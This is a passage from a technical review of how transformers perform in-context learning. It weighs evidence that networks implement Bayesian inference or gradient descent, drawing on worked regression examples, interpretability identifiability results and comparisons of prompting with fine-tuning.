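1. The network and the Bayesian predictor compute the same function over a stated range of inputs, including unusual ones.
2. A simple mapping takes the network's internal states to Bayesian quantities such as posterior odds.
3. Intervening on those states changes the predictions as the Bayesian model implies.
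4. The network makes errors that the proposed mechanism predicts and rival accounts do not.

Unusual inputs matter because the candidates often make nearly the same predictions on typical ones. After 80 heads and 20 tails, which is typical of the 0.8 coin, the two-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 0.80 and the uniform prior gives 0.794. Their predictions differ clearly after 60 heads and 40 tails, but such sequences are too rare in training on the two coins to affect the average loss much.

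The second condition needs a comparison with untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes linear probes trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a 2018 language model. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes trained on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The same could easily happen with coins. An untrained attention layer with small weights roughly averages its inputs, so its output contains the proportion of heads. In prompts of a fixed length, the log-odds is a linear function of that proportion, so a linear probe could read the log-odds from an untrained network.

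Errors can reveal which mechanism a network uses. Suppose the log-odds network cannot store a value beyond ±5.545, which is four tosses' worth. After 20 heads it is stuck at 5.545, and 4 tails then bring it back to 0, so it predicts 0.5 where the correct answer is 0.8. If the tails come first, it ends at 5.545 and predicts almost exactly 0.8. A counting network whose counts stop at 20 handles both orders correctly, but after 30 heads and 20 tails both of its counts are 20, so it predicts 0.5. The exact Bayesian predictor makes neither error. If the networks have such limits, a researcher can use these errors to distinguish the two mechanisms from outputs alone and to identify the range within which the Bayesian description holds.

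Using the Bayesian model as a summary requires only the first condition, while claiming that a network uses a posterior requires the first three. The fourth helps when several mechanisms meet the other three conditions. Some small networks meet several of these conditions, but evidence for different conditions often comes from different networks, in which case it cannot show that both explanations are true of any one network.

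### Whether a Bayesian model can fit anything

Meeting the first condition shows little if a researcher can always find a prior that makes the observed behaviour Bayesian. Bowers and Davis criticize Bayesian psychology on these grounds. One of their examples is an illusion in which objects seem to move more slowly when contrast is low. A Bayesian model from 2002 explained it by a prior belief that objects tend to move slowly, which has more influence when the visual evidence is poor. The modellers had no direct evidence for this prior. Later experiments found that fast objects at low contrast often seem to move faster than they really do. Defenders of the theory replied that a prior that rises at high speeds could fit such data too.

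The assumed goal can be equally flexible. Football goalkeepers save more penalties if they wait to see where the ball goes, yet they usually jump early. Researchers called jumping early optimal, arguing that goalkeepers also want to avoid the regret of having stood still. Bowers and Davis point out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers using the same approach would have called that optimal too.

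Jones and Love add that modellers rarely measure the environment the prior is supposed to come from or compare several Bayesian models of the same task. In their view, the choice of hypotheses and approximation methods often involves strong unstated assumptions, and it is unclear which of these are meant as claims about the mind.

Griffiths and colleagues reply that critics have confused models with frameworks. A specific Bayesian model, with a specified prior and likelihood, makes predictions that can fail. The Bayesian framework cannot be falsified, but neither can the framework of neural networks or the germ theory of disease, and scientists judge frameworks by whether they keep producing useful models. Griffiths and colleagues also do not accept that Bayesian models have more freedom than others. A neural network modeller chooses an architecture, a learning rule and a training set, though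 these choices are less visible than a prior. Some Bayesian modellers also fix the prior in advance. In a 2006 study, Griffiths and Tenenbaum measured the distributions of various everyday quantities and derived their predictions from those measurements.

Bowers and Davis (2012) object that a Bayesian analysis has to assume near-optimality from the start, and that in practice people treat a successful model as evidence of optimality. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues reply that Jones and Love criticize a position that no one holds, because Bayesian cognitive scientists already study algorithms and representations and compare models rigorously.

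Neither side is entirely right, but the reply is stronger for small transformers than for people. Researchers who generate the training data themselves know the distribution of tasks, so they can write down the Bayesian prediction before they look at the network's, and they can't adjust the prior afterwards. They regain some freedom when training covers a limited number of tasks, because either the memorizing or the generalizing predictor could then explain the results. If they can choose between the two, or mix them, after seeing the results, many more outcomes will look Bayesian. The choice explains the network's behavior only if a theory predicts which predictor the network should resemble under which conditions.

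This criticism applies to a language model trained on web text almost as it does to people, because nobody can write down the model's prior. A fair test would be to estimate a prior from one set of prompts and then use it, unchanged, to predict the model's responses to another set.

### Many mechanisms that pass the same tests

Mechanistic explanations have a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or detecting (1, 0) and (0, 1) separately. These procedures have different intermediate values, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

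Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, they could read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate values under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 different placements.

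As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

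Some of this matters less for in-context learning than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a claim that a network uses a posterior can be true even if we are unsure where the posterior is. The circuit search tested only whether part of the network reproduces the output by itself, which is a weaker test than swapping activations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few chances to detect a wrong algorithm, whereas a regression prompt offers a continuous range of values to swap. The networks were not transformers either. Still, two different algorithms passed the stricter test perfectly in one network, so the third condition cannot identify an algorithm unless the interventions are chosen to distinguish it from the alternatives.

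*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalises this point. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Under the standard analysis of the time, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper proposes that researchers test explanations of networks against randomised networks, as they would test any statistical finding, and report all the explanations when several fit equally well.

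Its simplest example has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ that each copy $X$, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node alone leaves the output correct, so "the circuit is $A$", "the circuit is $B$" and "the circuit is both" all fit. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. But setting $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 makes the output 1, and the explanation that mentions only $B$ wrongly predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only $A$, which leaves the circuit with both nodes.

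Testing more interventions can never add to the set of explanations that fit exactly. The partial swap of the coin counts works in the same way. In both examples we know beforehand which intervention to try, but in a large network we usually do not. A coarser description can sometimes avoid this problem, because it may be true regardless of which redundant pathway carries the information.

Realists hold that a network runs one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a view of this kind, arguing that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its internal structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, though it does not reject realism. The coin example suggests that both points are right, because whether a network has separate counts is a fact about it, even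 if every test so far has missed the difference.

Pragmatists care less about whether an explanation is unique. Méloux and colleagues note that, on this view, several explanations may be acceptable if each lets people predict and control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but give identical predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this view but insists that an explanation that looks useful must also be compared with a random baseline. Usefulness also depends on the purpose. Either description of the counting network predicts its response to ordinary prompts, but editing the count of heads requires the finer one.

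A third response is to choose among explanations by their general merits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two research groups gave mutually inconsistent explanations of what appeared to be the same model. They propose criteria from the philosophy of science, including simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary. Being hard to vary means that no small change to an explanation $E$ raises the score

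$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity, so the score balances fit against simplicity. A prior that can bend to fit each new experiment on perceived speed does poorly on this criterion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts such preferences as a kind of prior over explanations, but observes that they cannot break a tie like the one between $A$ and $B$. Simplicity is also a doubtful guide to a trained network, which often has redundant pathways that the simplest explanation would leave out.

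It may be easier to establish that two networks share an algorithm than to identify that algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hand-wrote six transformers that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. Sun and Toneva made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, and measured how well a linear function could translate one network's activations into another's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the counting algorithms.

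The comparison also separated two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a task for which earlier researchers had found different circuits. Average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. In principle, the approach should also separate the two coin networks, because a linear function can turn the counts into the log-odds but no function can recover the counts from the log-odds. However, Sun and Toneva generate variants of a trained network by altering the components outside its known circuit. This requires finding the circuit first, and when Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits, they found many that fit.

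## Where gradient descent and Bayesian inference predict the same thing

Most of the evidence for gradient descent comes from linear regression, where a Bayesian predictor can give exactly the same answers. A network that matches one may therefore match the other, and the two can be distinguished only by prompts on which their predictions differ.

### The posterior mean as a penalized fit

Suppose that each component of the hidden vector $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and that the outputs have Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives, up to a constant,

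$$-\log p(w\mid D) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is also Gaussian, and its mean is the point where this expression is smallest. Let $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$, and let the columns of $X$ be the example inputs. Multiplying by $\sigma^2$ and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i + \lambda w = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat w = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Xy .$$

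This is ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$. Noisy outputs or a narrow prior make the penalty larger and pull the estimate towards zero.

Gradient descent on the same penalized loss multiplies the difference between the weights and $\hat w$ by $I - \eta(XX^\top + \lambda I)$ at each step. If the step size $\eta$ is small enough, the weights converge to $\hat w$, the posterior mean. The two accounts are compatible here because the prior and noise determine the loss, and gradient descent is one way to minimize it.

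### Stopping early instead of adding a penalty

The attention construction described earlier has no penalty and takes only a few steps from zero. Stopping early also keeps the estimate small, though not in quite the same way. To compare the two, consider a single eigenvector of $XX^\top$. Its eigenvalue $L$ is the sum of the squared inputs in that direction. Let $b$ be the least squares estimate in that direction. Each step of descent on half the summed squared error moves the estimate a fraction $\eta L$ of the way to $b$. After $t$ steps from zero, the estimate and the posterior mean are

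$$w_t = \big[1-(1-\eta L)^t\big]\,b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat w = \frac{L}{L+\lambda}\,b .$$

Early-stopped gradient descent and the posterior mean both shrink $b$ most in directions where the inputs vary little. They shrink it equally when $(1-\eta L)^t = \lambda/(L+\lambda)$. For fixed $\eta$, $t$ and $\lambda$, and steps too small to overshoot, this holds for at most one positive value of $L$, because the difference between the logarithms of the two sides is a concave function of $L$ that is zero at $L=0$ and can be zero at only one other point. Early stopping therefore cannot reproduce the posterior mean exactly if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

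Gradient descent can come close to ridge regression, however. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They proved that when the stopping time is matched to the ridge penalty, its expected squared error in estimating $w$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, whatever the inputs. When both methods are tuned optimally and their errors are averaged over the prior, the ratio is at most 1.22. Similar error curves are therefore poor evidence for either account.

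Ali and colleagues also proved that every step of gradient descent gives the exact solution of some penalized regression. In the notation above, the penalty in a direction with eigenvalue $L$ is

$$q = \frac{L}{(1-\eta L)^{-t}-1},$$

which is $1/\eta - L$ after one step. Early-stopped descent thus always matches the posterior mean for some Gaussian prior, but that prior changes with the inputs in the prompt, whereas a real prior is fixed before the examples arrive.

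### A worked comparison

For the earlier examples (1, 2) and (2, 3), with prior and noise variances of 1, we have $\lambda = 1$, $L = 1^2 + 2^2 = 5$ and $Xy = 2 + 6 = 8$. The posterior mean is $8/(5+1) = 1.333$, and one gradient step of size 1/6 from zero gives the same value. A second step gives 1.556, because descent on the unpenalized loss converges to the least squares estimate of 1.6. Descent on the penalized loss with the same step size would stay at 1.333. The penalty's gradient is zero at zero, so the first step is the same with or without the penalty, and we can't tell from that step alone whether the loss includes one.

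The agreement disappears if the prompt contains only the first example:

| Estimate of the weight | (1, 2) only | (1, 2) and (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | 1.000 | 1.333 |
| One gradient step of size 1/6 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| Two gradient steps | 0.611 | 1.556 |
| Least squares | 2.000 | 1.600 |
| Posterior mean, weight is 1 or 2 | 1.622 | 1.622 |

With one example, $L$ is 1, and the single step corresponds to a penalty of $6-1=5$ instead of 1. About four steps of this size would get near the posterior mean.

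The last row uses a different prior, in which the weight is 1 or 2 with equal probability. On the first example, a weight of 2 fits perfectly and a weight of 1 is off by 1, so the odds in favour of 2 are $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ and the mean is 1.62. The second example leaves the mean unchanged, because a weight of 1 predicts 2 and a weight of 2 predicts 4, which are equally far from 3. This mean is above the least squares estimate from the two examples together, so ridge regression can't reach it, and gradient descent from zero can reach it only by overshooting that estimate.

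Doubling every $y_i$ provides another test. It doubles the estimate from ridge regression or from any number of gradient steps from zero, because both are linear in the outputs. With the two-valued prior, the estimate can never exceed 2, so it cannot always double.

Varying the prompt length, or using inputs that vary much more in one direction than another, can distinguish a fixed number of gradient steps from Bayesian inference with a Gaussian prior. When the examples are noisy, the posterior mean also differs from the result of running unpenalized gradient descent to convergence, at least in short prompts. Without noise the two are the same, even when there are too few examples to determine $w$, because both then give the smallest weight vector that fits the examples. No test of the predictions can distinguish the posterior mean from gradient descent run to convergence on the correctly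 penalized loss. Distinguishing Bayesian inference from every linear method of this kind requires a non-Gaussian prior.

### Squared error rewards only the mean

Most of the regression networks discussed so far output a single number and minimize squared error. If $\bar y$ is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution for a query, the expected loss of a prediction $\hat y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - y)^2 \mid x, D\big] = (\hat y - \bar y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid x, D).$$

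The network's output does not affect the variance, so training only pushes the output toward $\bar y$. In the example above, the prediction for a query of 3 has a mean of 4 and a variance of $9/6 + 1 = 2.5$. If the prior and noise variances were both 100, $\lambda$ would still be 1 and the mean would still be 4, but the variance would be 250. The same network could predict optimally in both cases without computing anything that distinguishes them, so matching the posterior mean is not evidence that a network represents uncertainty.

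Testing for uncertainty requires a network that outputs a distribution, but even that does not distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) shows by construction that a transformer can use gradient descent to approximate both the mean and the variance of the posterior predictive distribution, then convert them into probabilities for ranges of output values. The construction is for Gaussian process regression, where the mean and the variance are both solutions of linear problems.

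### How predictions change with noise and size

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) compared transformers directly with both kinds of predictor. They showed that a transformer layer can move, multiply, divide or linearly combine parts of its activations, and built two learning algorithms from these operations. One takes a gradient step on a single example and needs activations whose size is proportional to the input dimension $d$.

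The other adds one example to a ridge regression solution, using the Sherman–Morrison formula for updating the inverse of a matrix $A$:

$$(A + xx^\top)^{-1} = A^{-1} - \frac{A^{-1}xx^\top A^{-1}}{1 + x^\top A^{-1}x} .$$

In the worked example, $A^{-1}$ starts at 1, then falls to 1/2 after the first input and 1/6 after the second. Multiplying these last two values by the running total of $x_iy_i$ at each step gives the posterior means 1 and 1.333. This algorithm is much more plainly Bayesian than gradient descent because it tracks uncertainty as well as a best guess. If $A$ starts at $\lambda I$, $\sigma^2A^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance. The algorithm also needs more memory, on the order of $d^2$ numbers.

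The trained networks were ordinary transformers with softmax attention. On noiseless problems in eight dimensions, a 16-layer network's predictions were close to those of least squares, and much less close to those of one gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, or nearest-neighbour methods. With fewer than eight examples, its predictions matched those of the smallest weight vector that fit the examples. As explained above, Bayesian inference and converged gradient descent both predict this.

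Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise and the prior variance and found that the ridge penalty best describing each network's predictions was always the Bayes-optimal one, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. This rules out unpenalized gradient descent run to convergence, but gradient descent that stops at the right moment or includes the penalty could give nearly the same predictions.

The algorithm that best matched the networks' predictions also depended on depth. On noiseless data, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though even that fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The match to ridge regression is puzzling on a Bayesian view, because the optimal penalty without noise is zero. Early stopping could explain it, since a few unpenalized gradient steps shrink the estimate much as a penalty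 does. The comparison included only one step or one pass of gradient descent, so it did not test whether several steps would fit better.

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes on the networks' activations, using problems in four dimensions. The probes could recover $Xy$ from around layer 7 and the least squares weights from around layer 12. Small nonlinear probes did better than linear ones, so the networks did not store these quantities as simply as the constructions do. Probes were much worse at recovering $Xy$ from a control network trained with one fixed weight vector, which could solve its task without learning from the prompt. However, ridge regression and gradient descent both use $Xy$ and both end with a weight estimate, so finding the two in this order fits either method. The study also did not intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses either quantity.

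These matches hold for prompts like those in training, but more recent work has found that they can fail on other prompts. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer trained on least squares problems did badly when the distribution of the outputs changed, whereas gradient descent did not. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, also dispute that matching predictions show a transformer has learned the algorithm. Exact least squares would still work on rescaled outputs, whether derived from Bayes' rule or reached by gradient descent. The failure is therefore evidence against both accounts if they are supposed to hold for all inputs.

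### One attention layer and the Bayes-optimal predictor

For a single layer of linear attention, theory can show how close a network comes to Bayesian inference. Wu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?*, studied a version of the layer with some weights fixed at zero, which can compute only one step of preconditioned gradient descent. If the inputs have covariance $\Lambda$ and training prompts contain $N$ examples, the best such layer and the Bayes-optimal predictor estimate $w$ from a test prompt of $M$ examples as

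$$\hat w_{\text{layer}} = \Big(\tfrac{N+1}{N}\Lambda + \tfrac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Lambda + \lambda}{N} I\Big)^{-1}\frac{Xy}{M}, \qquad \hat w_{\text{Bayes}} = \Big(\tfrac{1}{M}XX^\top + \tfrac{\lambda}{M} I\Big)^{-1}\frac{Xy}{M} .$$

The Bayes-optimal predictor uses the actual inputs in the prompt, while the layer has to use a matrix learned in training, which depends on the average covariance and on $N$. Without noise, this is the matrix that Ahn and colleagues derived.

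Wu and colleagues proved that the two nevertheless have similar average errors when $M$ is close to $N$ and the signal is not much stronger than the noise, in the sense that the errors improve at the same rate, though they can differ in size. For example, take standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions, with 40 examples in both training and test prompts. If the noise and the signal have equal variance, the formula gives the layer an error (beyond the noise itself) of 51% of the signal's variance, while a standard large-dimension approximation gives about 41% for ridge regression. Without noise, the layer's error is still 34%, while the Bayes-optimal predictor makes none, because 40 examples determine $w$ exactly. The layer is close to Bayes-optimal mainly when noise limits how accurate any predictor can be.

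The gap also grows when test prompts are much shorter than training prompts. If the eigenvalues of $\Lambda$ fall as $1/i^2$, the layer's error is about $\sqrt{N/M}$ times that of ridge regression, ignoring constants, so test prompts a quarter as long as the training prompts give roughly twice ridge regression's error. In the worked example, a layer that divides by the number of examples and gives 1.333 for two examples would give 0.667 for one, where the posterior mean is 1. Simulations by Wu and colleagues with 40 training examples in 20 dimensions showed the predicted gap.

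### Priors that are not Gaussian

In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) trained transformers, usually with 12 layers, on a wide range of priors. Their cleanest test used ten-dimensional weight vectors in which the first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability and the others were standard Gaussian. For this prior, the posterior mean averages two regression solutions, one for each value of the first weight, in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

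A single noiseless example shows how different this is from ridge regression. If $r^2$ is the sum of the squares of the other nine inputs, the posterior mean of the first weight is

$$3\tanh\!\left(\frac{3x_1y}{r^2}\right).$$

When all ten inputs equal 1, doubling the output from 3 to 6 raises the estimate only from 2.28 to 2.89, whereas a linear method starting from zero would double its estimate. The network's errors and the weights implied by its predictions matched those of the Bayesian predictor almost exactly at every prompt length. This rules out ordinary gradient descent on the squared error as a description of what the network computes, but the network could still be doing gradient descent on some other loss.

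*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a consistent result for a transformer trained on a mixture of linear regression and regression on $\tanh(x)$. The model's predictions and implied coefficients followed those of the Bayesian mixture, and after three or four examples they were about as good as if the model had been given the task type.

Other results by Panwar and colleagues are less decisive. A transformer trained on Gaussian weights with very unequal variances matched the exact posterior mean, but gradient descent preconditioned with the prior covariance converges to the same solution. In another task, every weight was 1 or −1. These weights have the same mean and variance as standard Gaussian weights, so ridge regression has the same average error on both. The transformer did better than least squares when there were fewer examples than dimensions, which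 shows that it used the prior.

On a version of this task in eight dimensions, the transformer's errors matched those of a numerical estimate of the posterior mean. Without noise, one example with Gaussian inputs is enough to identify the weights, because each of the 256 candidate weight vectors gives a different output. The exact posterior mean must therefore be much better than a network that needs several examples, so the agreement is only with an approximation. In 20 dimensions, the transformer's implied weights began to look like 1s and −1s only after about ten examples, so this network used the prior but did not come close to exact Bayesian inference.

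Panwar and colleagues also tested whether transformers have a built-in preference for simple functions. A transformer trained on sums of sine and cosine waves showed no preference for low frequencies when all frequencies were equally common in training. It favoured low frequencies in short prompts when they were more common in training, and high frequencies when those were more common, as expected if the preference came from the prior.

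### Limited capacity as an explanation

If Bayesian prediction minimizes the training loss, it is not obvious why small networks should resemble gradient descent. Panwar and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference available to a network with limited depth, width or training. They base this on earlier results, including the changes with depth that Akyürek and colleagues found, and do not test it directly.

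Squared error rewards only closeness to the posterior mean, so a fully trained network computes the best approximation to that mean that it can represent. This part of the hypothesis follows from the loss, but the claim that the approximation is gradient descent needs separate evidence.

Mahankali and colleagues proved the claim for one layer of linear attention. In the restricted layer studied by Wu and colleagues, every function the layer can compute is a form of gradient step, so the architecture alone guarantees the form of the algorithm. The prior and the noise determine the matrix that multiplies the gradient. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, noise as strong as the signal lowers the factor on the averaged gradient step from 0.66 to 0.49. Gradient descent alone would not predict this change, so the Bayesian account adds information even in this case.

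With more layers, gradient descent uses depth inefficiently because the number of steps it needs grows in proportion to the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives a construction for approximating least squares whose depth grows at about this rate. Iterative Newton's method instead repeatedly replaces an estimate $Q$ of the inverse of $XX^\top$ with $2Q - Q\,XX^\top Q$. In a direction with eigenvalue $L$, each iteration squares the remaining error $1-LQ$, so $k$ iterations reduce the error as much as $2^k$ gradient steps from the same starting point.

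*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that trained transformers improved across layers at about the rate of Newton's method. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and some layers made as much as hundreds of gradient descent steps. These networks also have limited capacity, but plain gradient descent does not seem to be the best approximation available to them.

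Even very small networks may have alternatives. In regression with a single weight, inverting $XX^\top$ only requires a division, which layer normalization can perform. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small transformer that computes least squares this way and reports that some trained networks mainly used the same method. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives a similar construction for masked attention, in which each position can attend only to earlier ones.

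Outside ordinary regression, networks that fall short of Bayesian inference do not necessarily match gradient descent instead. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on functions whose weights were all 1 or −1, and its errors followed those of a method that fits the examples while keeping the largest weight as small as possible. On functions built from square waves (Haar wavelets), their usual network had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, while a larger one with 24 layers reached 0.07, the same as the Bayesian predictor. Capacity evidently limited the smaller network, but the study did not compare its errors with those of gradient descent.

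Feder and Urbanke interpret such shortfalls using older results on predictors with a fixed number of internal states, whose excess loss disappears only as the number of states grows. They suggest that depth, width and training play the same role in transformers. This supports the idea that capacity limits how closely a network can approximate Bayesian prediction, but it doesn't imply that the approximation will be gradient descent. The evidence so far supports the gradient descent claim only for networks with a single layer of linear attention.

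## Whether the update inside the model is gradient descent

Several papers describe in-context learning in deeper networks with softmax attention, including language models, as gradient descent. This can mean three things. The weakest claim is that one can rewrite the model's output as if the prompt had changed the weights. A stronger claim is that this change also resembles a gradient step on a stated loss, such as the loss for fine-tuning the model (training its weights further) on the same examples. The strongest claim is that the network computes the gradient step during the forward pass and uses the result.

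Algebra is enough to prove that a network's computation can be rewritten as a gradient step, and measurements can show that the two are similar. Showing that the network uses a gradient step requires interventions on its activations.

### Rewriting the prompt as a change of weights

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, start from an ordinary linear layer with weights $W_0$. Gradient descent adds $\Delta W = \sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $x_i$ is a training input and $e_i$ is the error signal for that input, multiplied by the step size. For a new input $x$, the trained layer outputs

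$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

The sum is linear attention, with the errors as values, the training inputs as keys and $x$ as the query. A trained linear layer is therefore equivalent to the untrained layer plus attention over its training data.

Dai, Sun and colleagues then run the argument in reverse. Let the columns of $X'$ be the tokens of the examples in a prompt and the columns of $X$ those of the query text. Without the softmax, an attention head with key matrix $W_K$ and value matrix $W_V$ outputs

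$$W_VX(W_KX)^\top q + W_VX'(W_KX')^\top q = \big(W_{\text{zero}} + \Delta W_{\text{ctx}}\big)\,q, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{ctx}} = \sum_i (W_Vx'_i)(W_Kx'_i)^\top .$$

Here $W_{\text{zero}}$ is the matrix the head would apply if the prompt contained no examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues call the values $W_Vx'_i$ "meta-gradients" and conclude that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning.

However, the reverse argument loses the connection to prediction error. In the trained layer, $e_i$ depends on how far a prediction was from its target, but $W_Vx'_i$ in the attention head need not depend on any error, because the equation holds for every value matrix, including a random one. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues provides a value matrix that computes an error for regression, but the rewriting doesn't show that the value matrices in GPT do so. Dai, Sun and colleagues also acknowledge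 that softmax attention may work in a more complicated way.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, found a rewriting that is exact even with the softmax. They move the effect of the context into the feedforward block that follows the attention layer. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of that block, $a$ the attention output for the query without the context, and $a_C$ the output with it. We want a matrix $M$ for which $(W+M)\,a = Wa_C$, so that the changed weights give the same result without the context. The solution with the smallest sum of squared entries is

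$$M = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by $a$ gives $W(a_C-a)$, which is exactly the missing part. $M$ has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector, and it exists whenever $a$ is not zero.

Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, $a = (1,0)$ and $a_C = (1,2)$. Then $M$ has a 2 in its lower left corner and zeros elsewhere, and $(W+M)\,a = (1,2)$. If a second query has the attention output $(0,1)$, this $M$ has no effect on it, even if the real context would have changed the output. Each query therefore needs its own $M$, whereas fine-tuning produces one weight change for all queries. Dherin and colleagues also fitted a single $M$ to many queries for a one-layer regression transformer. With up to 100 queries in the fit, this approximation became nearly as accurate on new queries as on the fitted ones.

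Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position, every layer and the arrangement of residual connections and layer normalisation in standard transformers. If $f$ is the input to the feedforward block without the context and $g_i$ is its input at position $i$ with the context, the change of weights is

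$$\Delta W_i = \frac{W(g_i - f)\,f^\top}{\lVert f\rVert^2}.$$

The residual stream also carries information around the block, so the rewriting has to change the block's final bias as well. On a five-layer regression transformer, the rewritten network's predictions closely matched the original network's.

The result depends little on attention, because the general formula works for any vector $g_i$ and any nonzero $f$, wherever they come from. Dherin and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers recurrent networks, prompts without a task and networks with untrained weights.

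They go on to write the changes as gradient descent. Adding the context tokens one at a time gives a series of weight matrices $W_0, W_1, W_2, \ldots$, with changes $G_i = W_{i+1} - W_i$. Each change is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{tr}(G_i^\top W),$$

where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ (the sum of the diagonal entries) here multiplies matching entries of $G_i$ and $W$ and adds them up. As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, this is true of any series whatever. The numbers 3, 7 and 1, for example, are gradient descent with a step size of 1 on the losses $-4w$ and then $6w$. One constructs these losses from the steps after the fact, so they reveal nothing about what the steps achieve. "Gradient descent" is an informative description only if one can state the loss without first looking at the steps.

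Dherin and colleagues say that the network never computes $M$. They claim only that its output is the same as if the weights had changed. For linear attention with suitably chosen weights, they show that the change reduces to a gradient step on the squared error of the examples. This result is more substantial, but it depends on the chosen weights, as does the construction by von Oswald and colleagues.

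### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

For a language model, the obvious loss to state in advance is the fine-tuning loss. Dai, Sun and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning on six text classification tasks, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Each model received the same examples, at most 32, either in its prompt or as training data. To stay close to the theory, they fine-tuned only the key and value matrices and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt.

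| Measure | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine similarity of the changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine similarity of attention scores within the query text | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random attention |

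The percentages in the top row are high partly because prompting is accurate. The smaller model's average accuracy was about 55% without examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 75% with examples in the prompt. On one set of film reviews, prompting corrected 91.8% of the errors that fine-tuning corrected, but it also classified 92.7% of all reviews correctly, so the overlap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The gap in average accuracy is a reason to doubt that prompting and this kind of fine-tuning make the same change.

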